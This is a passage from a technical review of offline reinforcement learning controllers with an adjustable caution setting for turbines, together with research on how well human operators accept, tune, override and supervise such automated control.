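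Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends instead on a limit to how fast performance can change, which an engineer can at least discuss. If the return changes by at most 20 per unit of λ and is at least 9 at λ = 0.3, it doesn't fall below a floor of 8 up to λ = 0.35. But the limit has to come from prior knowledge, because measuring it would require trials that might be unsafe. LION's return sometimes dropped sharply over a small part of the range when training used only one dynamics model, and a limit that allowed for such drops would make the search very slow. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists safety during tuning among the field's important research directions.

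### Adjusting caution from each new observation

These searches need one or more complete runs to evaluate a setting. Hong and colleagues' method can respond sooner because its controller changes the caution setting δ according to how well each level of caution fits what has happened since deployment.

The controller tests how well each δ fits using the Bellman error, described earlier for offline selection. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the controller has just received a reward of 1. At a cautious δ, the estimated value was 5 before the step and is 6 after it. The reward and the second estimate give 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the first estimate was 1.4 too low. At a bolder δ, the two estimates are 8 and 7.6, which give 1 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 7.84, so the error is 0.16. The controller squares these errors, adds them up over its history, and shifts towards the values of δ with the smallest totals.

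Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing lava. In the recorded data, the agent slipped in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. After deployment it slipped only 15 percent of the time, so a shorter, previously risky path became the better one. Over ten runs, their controller became less cautious and found that path, while a strongly cautious version of CQL kept to the longer one.

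The evidence from Atari games is weaker than it first looks. On the records of weak play, the method scored 78 and REM, an older method without this adjustment, scored 74, a difference within the margin of error. A small Bellman error also doesn't guarantee good performance, because estimates can be consistent along the paths in the data and still be wrong about untried ones.

### Dividing trials between testing and further training

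A plant can also let a policy keep learning from live data, which researchers call *fine-tuning*. The plant then has to divide a limited number of trials between finding out which policy is good and making a policy better.

*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* describes an algorithm that divides the budget among candidate policies as it runs. It starts with 16 candidates, trained with four methods and different settings. In each round it fine-tunes and tests one policy, then makes an optimistic forecast of how good that policy could become with the rest of the budget. It switches when the forecast falls below another candidate's. The next table gives average scores over 16 sets of simulated robot data, for a budget of 160,000 control steps. Random actions score 0, and 100 is the best score possible with perfect foresight.

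| Use of the budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| None; take the policy with the best offline estimate | 31.0 |
| Fine-tune that policy | 36.7 |
| Test every candidate equally and take the best | 78.5 |
| Test and fine-tune adaptively | 85.0 |

Most of the improvement came from testing. Choosing policies by their offline estimates, which came from fitted Q-evaluation, worked badly here. Fine-tuning could even make a policy worse. With records of a two-legged robot that included expert runs, fine-tuning the policy with the best offline estimate reduced its score from 23 to 6, while testing found a policy that scored 100. Testing failed only when none of the available policies was good. With records of a hopping robot acting at random, the policy it found scored 4, compared with 58 for fine-tuning and 62 for the adaptive method.

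A later study, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), covers more kinds of task, including mazes and robot arms. It gave each method a million steps. The adaptive method scored 82, compared with 64 for fine-tuning one randomly chosen policy and 63 for dividing the steps equally among all 16 policies. It did much worse on a simulated swimmer and a four-legged robot, where fine-tuning showed no benefit for a long time. There, the method used up its steps switching between policies without training any of them long enough to improve.

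At five seconds per step, 160,000 steps take about nine days and a million take about 58. The scores also count only the best policy found by the end. Bozkurt and colleagues give an example with three rounds of fine-tuning and two options. The first option gives a policy worth 1 with probability 0.9, and the second gives a policy worth 3 or 2 with probability 0.1 each. Otherwise, both give a policy worth nothing. The best plan is to try the second option first, because there is still time to fall back on the more reliable one. A failed try in a simulator uses up one round, but on a turbine that first try would have an 80 percent chance of running a useless policy.

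### Policies designed to go on adapting

If a policy will keep improving after deployment, training it to stay close to the recorded data may be the wrong aim. A strongly conservative policy gives unfamiliar actions almost no chance, so later learning may never discover that some of them are good. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should in this case produce a starting point for adaptation. A policy trained this way would remember what has happened since deployment, try some uncertain actions and correct itself when they fail. It might do this without further training, by taking its recent history as an input.

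On the two turbines that produced identical records, the modest policy B returned 12 per run, while the bold policy C returned 17 on the first and 3 on the second. If the two turbines are equally likely, the best fixed choice is B, which returns 120 over ten runs. A search that tries C once, then keeps it on the first turbine and switches to B on the second, returns 140.5 on average. This assumes that one run is enough to identify the turbine and does no lasting harm. If the trial on the second turbine causes damage that lowers the total return by more than 41, using B throughout is better.

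Ni and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous systems may need some conservatism, and cite LION as a way to adjust it after training. The two approaches could be combined, with λ limiting how far an adaptive policy may explore. Evidence that adaptive policies work in practice is still limited, since researchers have tested them mostly on simple choice problems or modified versions of existing tasks. The behavior an operator has learned to expect at λ = 0.4 may also change as the policy adapts.

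### When the measured return leaves something out

Faster or more careful search doesn't help with effects the program never measures. Swazinna and colleagues note that avoiding dangerous states matters most in safety-critical systems, but all four of AutoLION's measures depend only on return. SafeOpt's floor has the same limitation if it applies only to return.

The omission doesn't always lead to a worse choice. In the earlier example with one change at high load and another at low load, an operator who went back to λ = 0 after noticing the vibration missed a later improvement. A program that couldn't detect the vibration would continue past λ = 0.57, where the user is better off by 1. If the vibration's harm to the user were 6 instead of 4, the user would be worse off by 1, but the program would measure the same returns and choose the same setting.

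Slow wear is harder to handle. If damage from a trial at λ = 0.7 appears a month later, the program either fails to link it to the trial or attributes it to whichever setting is running by then. If the program leaves out a factor, it can also repeat that mistake on twenty turbines before the first bearing fails. Running one turbine at a new setting for months before changing the others would limit the damage, but it would give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

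Some omissions are easy to fix once someone notices them. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the drone work by giving SafeOpt safety limits that are separate from performance. With a vibration sensor, the program could learn how vibration changes with λ and avoid settings likely to exceed the limit. Nobody would have to decide how much fuel a unit of vibration is worth.

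When no sensor measures a problem, the program has to learn about it from the user. If an operator rejects λ = 0.45 and the program records only the return, it may well propose 0.45 again the following week. A builder can make the program exclude a rejected setting until the operator allows it again, and record the reason for the rejection so that engineers can look for a way to measure the problem. This still depends on an operator noticing the problem, which is less likely if automated tuning has given them little reason to watch the system.

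## How well people use the control they are given

An adjustable setting could help operators in four ways. They might accept a learned controller more readily, get better results from it, make it behave more as they prefer, and stay ready to take over when something goes wrong. These benefits don't have to occur together, since people can welcome a control that makes their results worse or does nothing. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on forecasts, prices and news feeds, and some of it applies to a turbine much better than the rest.

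### Does control make people accept a system?

People who learn that a forecasting algorithm makes mistakes often go back to their own judgement, even if they know that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than they do. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether letting people change the forecasts would reduce this aversion. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school students in a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups chose in advance whether to use the model's forecasts or rely entirely on their own.

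| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Accept them unchanged | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 online participants, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose it. A change of 2 percentiles does little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control, even if it wasn't enough to correct the model. They also used only part of the control they had, moving forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles when allowed 10, and by 1.3 when allowed 2.

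The third experiment matters most to a plant that plans to automate later. In the experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method they hadn't chosen, learned how large their errors were, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30 percent then chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had been required to accept them. Part of this difference may arise because people who had to accept the forecasts made none of their own, so they never saw how large their own errors would be. Still, letting operators adjust λ for a period might make them more willing to let an autopilot set it later.

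The main result has held up reasonably well. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle hire and let them choose whether to use a model that was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74 percent chose to use it, compared with 51 percent when they couldn't. Some people also saw charts of how the model used temperature, time of day and other inputs. Of those, 64 percent chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't see the charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so a better explanation might do more.

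Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, only partly confirmed the original findings and reported problems in reproducing them. They also tested giving people control over how a model was built. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Adding control over the forecasts did not reduce aversion further.

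Setting λ is more like choosing an algorithm than editing a forecast, because it changes how the controller behaves in every state. Cheng and Chouldechova's result is therefore encouraging. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also cites encouraging earlier research, which found that people who control a forecasting model's parameters can be more satisfied and make fewer changes to its forecasts afterwards. But a turbine operator is in a different position from an experiment participant earning a small bonus in a single session. The operator's alternative is usually the old controller, which has worked for years, rather than their own unaided judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves wanted their experiments repeated with professional forecasters.

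### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (2018) describes an interview study and an online experiment on settings for a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

The placebo effect of feed controls now looks much smaller than it first did. In *The Illusion of Control*, a slider that only shuffled the posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested the effect again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. In their study, 762 American adults each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with either no control, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, a fake slider that showed a random seventh of the posts at each position, or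 a button that only swapped the first two conversations. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points.

Only about 30 percent of the people given the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Merely having a slider on the screen had no clear effect, and neither did clicking for its own sake. These results fit the explanation that people who use a control expect it to improve the feed and then believe that it has. Hsu and colleagues found a similarly small effect among 123 regular Twitter users.

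A builder can install a placebo control by accident. On the industrial benchmark, for example, changing λ in λ-TD3+BC had almost no effect. An operator with such a policy could raise λ from 0.2 to 0.4, see the return rise because the weather had changed, and credit the new setting. Operators' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a control works, although someone running a turbine for months should be more likely to notice a placebo than someone using a feed for a minute.

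A blind test would be more convincing. An engineer could run the turbine in ten pairs of runs, using two settings of λ in random order within each pair, and ask the operator, with the display hidden, which run used the higher λ. Someone who was guessing would have about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine of the ten pairs right. An operator who can't pass this test may still benefit from λ, but needs to set it using measurements rather than impressions.

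### Do people improve the results?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The comparisons use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of −0.5 means the combination did half a standard deviation worse.

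| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

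People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Setting λ is a choice between options, so the most relevant task type is one in which the combination did worse than the better partner. Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered even more than the type of task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classifying images of birds were right 81 percent of the time and an AI system 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time but the people only 55 percent, and together they reached 69 percent.

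Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on that judgement. Similarly, in the off-switch model, a user helps only if the error rate of their approvals is below a threshold. An operator may be good at recognising a bad vibration, like the people classifying birds, but poor at predicting fatigue in an unfamiliar regime, like the people judging hotel reviews.

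The average of −0.23 shouldn't settle whether to let people choose λ, because the experiments measured how often people reached an answer that researchers could score. They did not measure whether people satisfied preferences that the score left out, and satisfying those preferences is the main reason for letting a person choose λ.

People can fail to correct advice when it most needs correcting. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people the same student forecasting task and let them choose between advice from an algorithm and equally accurate advice from another person. They chose the algorithm in 66 percent of cases when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and in 73 percent when they could adjust it. People who could adjust the advice were also more confident in their final predictions, but their adjustments made those predictions less accurate. They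 changed the worst recommendations less often than the better ones, and by smaller amounts.

A likely reason is that a misleading student profile misleads both the algorithm and the person reading it. Similarly, if the policy overestimates the value of an operating regime that is missing from the turbine's records, the operators who produced those records have no experience of that regime either.

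Limiting how much people can change reduces the damage. In the second round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. These people had chosen their methods, but groups randomly offered the limited method also did better than groups offered the unlimited one. People were about equally satisfied with both. A plant could apply this by letting operators move λ only within a set range, for example between 0.2 and 0.5, if engineers have good reason to trust that range. The experiments suggest that operators would accept the narrower range almost as readily. However, it would also stop an operator who had a good reason to choose 0.1, so operators should always be able to return to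 λ = 0.

### Learning from the outcome

The experiments may understate how well people can do, because most gave them no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 decisions and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which people found out whether their decisions were right.

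With such feedback, combinations of people and AI did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its output (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Perhaps people can use an explanation well only once they have seen when the AI goes wrong. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern, but Berger and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for each of the factors in the original analysis.

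Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. Operators who adjust λ get both kinds, because returns vary from run to run and wear appears late. A plant could help by showing averages over many similar runs instead of the latest reading, and by displaying early signs of wear.

People may also be better at rejecting bad settings than at finding the best one. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that people choosing forecasting models don't always pick the best one but are often good at avoiding the worst. In the turbine example, the return is 10, 12, 11, 14, 9 and 3 at six values of λ from 0 to 1. A user who picked at random would average 9.8, slightly less than the old controller's 10. A user who could rule out only the worst setting, λ = 1, and picked at random from the rest would average 11.2. An algorithm that searches the range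 could find 14, so this skill makes the user more useful for checking an algorithm's proposals than for replacing its search.

### When overriding pays

Experiments inside companies come closer to an operator's situation, since the people involved know the business and may have information that the algorithm lacks. Algorithms can go wrong when no one supervises them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that automatic pricing once listed a textbook at $23 million, and another time priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone watching would have stopped these errors, but the need for an override is usually less obvious.

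Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides lowered profitability by about 6 percent overall. But they raised it for products in their growth stage, for which past sales were a weak guide, and lowered it for mature and declining products, whose sales history already reflected most of what the merchants knew.

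Private knowledge therefore has to add something to the data, and people have to use it selectively. Suppose an override gains 4 points in the tenth of cases where the person knows something new, and loses 1 point in the rest. Averaged over all cases, people lose 0.5 points if they always override and gain 0.4 if they override only in that tenth.

The turbine's operator may know that the fuel supplier has changed, that a bearing is due for replacement or that an inspection found a crack. Those are good reasons to lower λ, and they may not be in the records. If the turbine has run well at 0.4 for a year, a general feeling that 0.4 is too high is a weaker reason, unless the operator can point to behaviour that the return doesn't measure.

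In two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied managers who monitor pricing algorithms and can override them. Some interventions improved the company's results and others harmed them, and an algorithm could help predict which would improve them. Learning to predict this takes a lot of data, which a retailer has because it prices hundreds of thousands of products. A plant where operators change λ twenty times a year has too little, but it could ask them to record the reason for each change and review the reasons later.

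Another way to use people's knowledge is to collect their judgements separately and combine them with the algorithm's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

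Averaging two values of λ doesn't work the same way. On the turbine with six settings, an operator might choose 0.2, which returns 12, and a program might choose 0.6, which returns 14. Their average, 0.4, returns only 11. It would make more sense to combine the operator's and the program's predictions for each setting, then choose the setting with the best combined prediction.

### Does the control give people what they want?

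A person can set a control accurately and still not get what they wanted if the control affects the wrong thing. Services with millions of users provide some evidence of this, though the evidence is stronger on how people react than on why.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router replaced users' own choice of model from a menu, and OpenAI removed older models from that menu at the same time. Many users protested, often because they missed the manner of GPT-4o, an older model. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again and let them choose between automatic routing, fast answers and longer reasoning.

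The router resembles an autopilot for λ, since both make a choice that users had made or could make themselves. The protests suggest that people valued things that routing for speed and quality didn't capture, such as a familiar tone. But the case doesn't show that users chose better than the router. The router malfunctioned on launch day, OpenAI changed several things at once, and people who complain in public may not be typical. Many of them wanted back a system they already knew. For a turbine, that is a reason to keep a reliable λ = 0 or the old controller itself, even if an algorithm normally chooses the setting.

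A more basic doubt about feed controls is whether the system responds to them at all. Hsu and colleagues note that platforms seldom document exactly what their settings do or make it easy to check. They cite Facebook's option to share data with "Friends Only", which still gave the data to apps those friends used. The case ended in a $5 billion settlement.

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers who installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none if the volunteer was in the comparison group. The controls helped, but much less than their labels suggest. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented about 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, and pressing "Not interested" prevented about 11 percent.

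A λ dial has an advantage here, because a builder can use the distance test described for LION to confirm that it controls closeness to the old controller. But the operator may care about something else, such as vibration, and turning λ down won't fix that if the old controller caused most of it. A builder could test for this problem by asking operators what they hope each change will do, then checking whether it happens. If they keep using λ to pursue the same goal, such as fewer starts, a separate control for that goal would probably serve them better.

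### Can people stay ready to take over?

A user who has found a good λ may have nothing to do for months. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to handle whatever they couldn't automate, so the operator gets the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that people can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens, so a human monitor is least dependable when the system rarely fails.

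An experiment published by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993 supports this. People performed several simulated flying tasks at once while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they noticed about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they noticed about four fifths. People who had only the gauges to watch noticed nearly all of the failures. This suggests that competing tasks were a large part of the problem, and an operator with twenty turbines has many of them.

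Rare faults also make it hard to know when to act. Suppose something is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 checks of the turbine, and the operator catches 90 percent of these faults but also wrongly suspects 1 percent of normal readings. About 11 of every 12 suspicions will then be false. An operator who goes back to λ = 0 each time will usually give up savings for nothing, and may soon hesitate to do it. Intervening remains useful only if it sacrifices little and operators are not blamed for false alarms.

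Advice can weaken an operator's judgement as well as their attention. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants with advice from a supposed AI system, which they saw either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect advice affected their judgement, especially when they saw it first. A plant could therefore ask operators for their own choice of λ before showing them the autopilot's. This takes longer, but λ changes rarely enough to allow it. The order matters less for a fault that requires action within seconds, because the operator has no time to judge it both before and after seeing the advice.

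Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Someone who may have to take over a turbine needs to practise running it with the conventional controller, not only moving λ. DeepThermal's operators, who decided whether to make each recommended change, probably kept more of this practice than they would have with a policy that acts on its own. People using a dial are involved while they search for a setting but much less once they have found one, so they need more practice after the tuning succeeds.

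No one in these experiments set how closely a learned controller follows past behaviour. Researchers could test this kind of control on a plant simulator by randomly assigning each operator a working λ dial, a dial that does nothing, or an autopilot. They would record the return, including wear that appears late, and ask operators which system they would keep. Having operators compare settings without knowing which is which would show whether they prefer the λ they chose, and simulating a sensor failure after several quiet hours would show how quickly they take over. If the true difference in return were 0.54 standard deviations, the size of the loss where AI was better alone, researchers would need about 54 operators in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A difference of 0.23 would require about 300 in each group, more operators than most companies employ. Researchers would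 need fewer if each operator tried all three systems, provided that experience with one doesn't change how they use the next.
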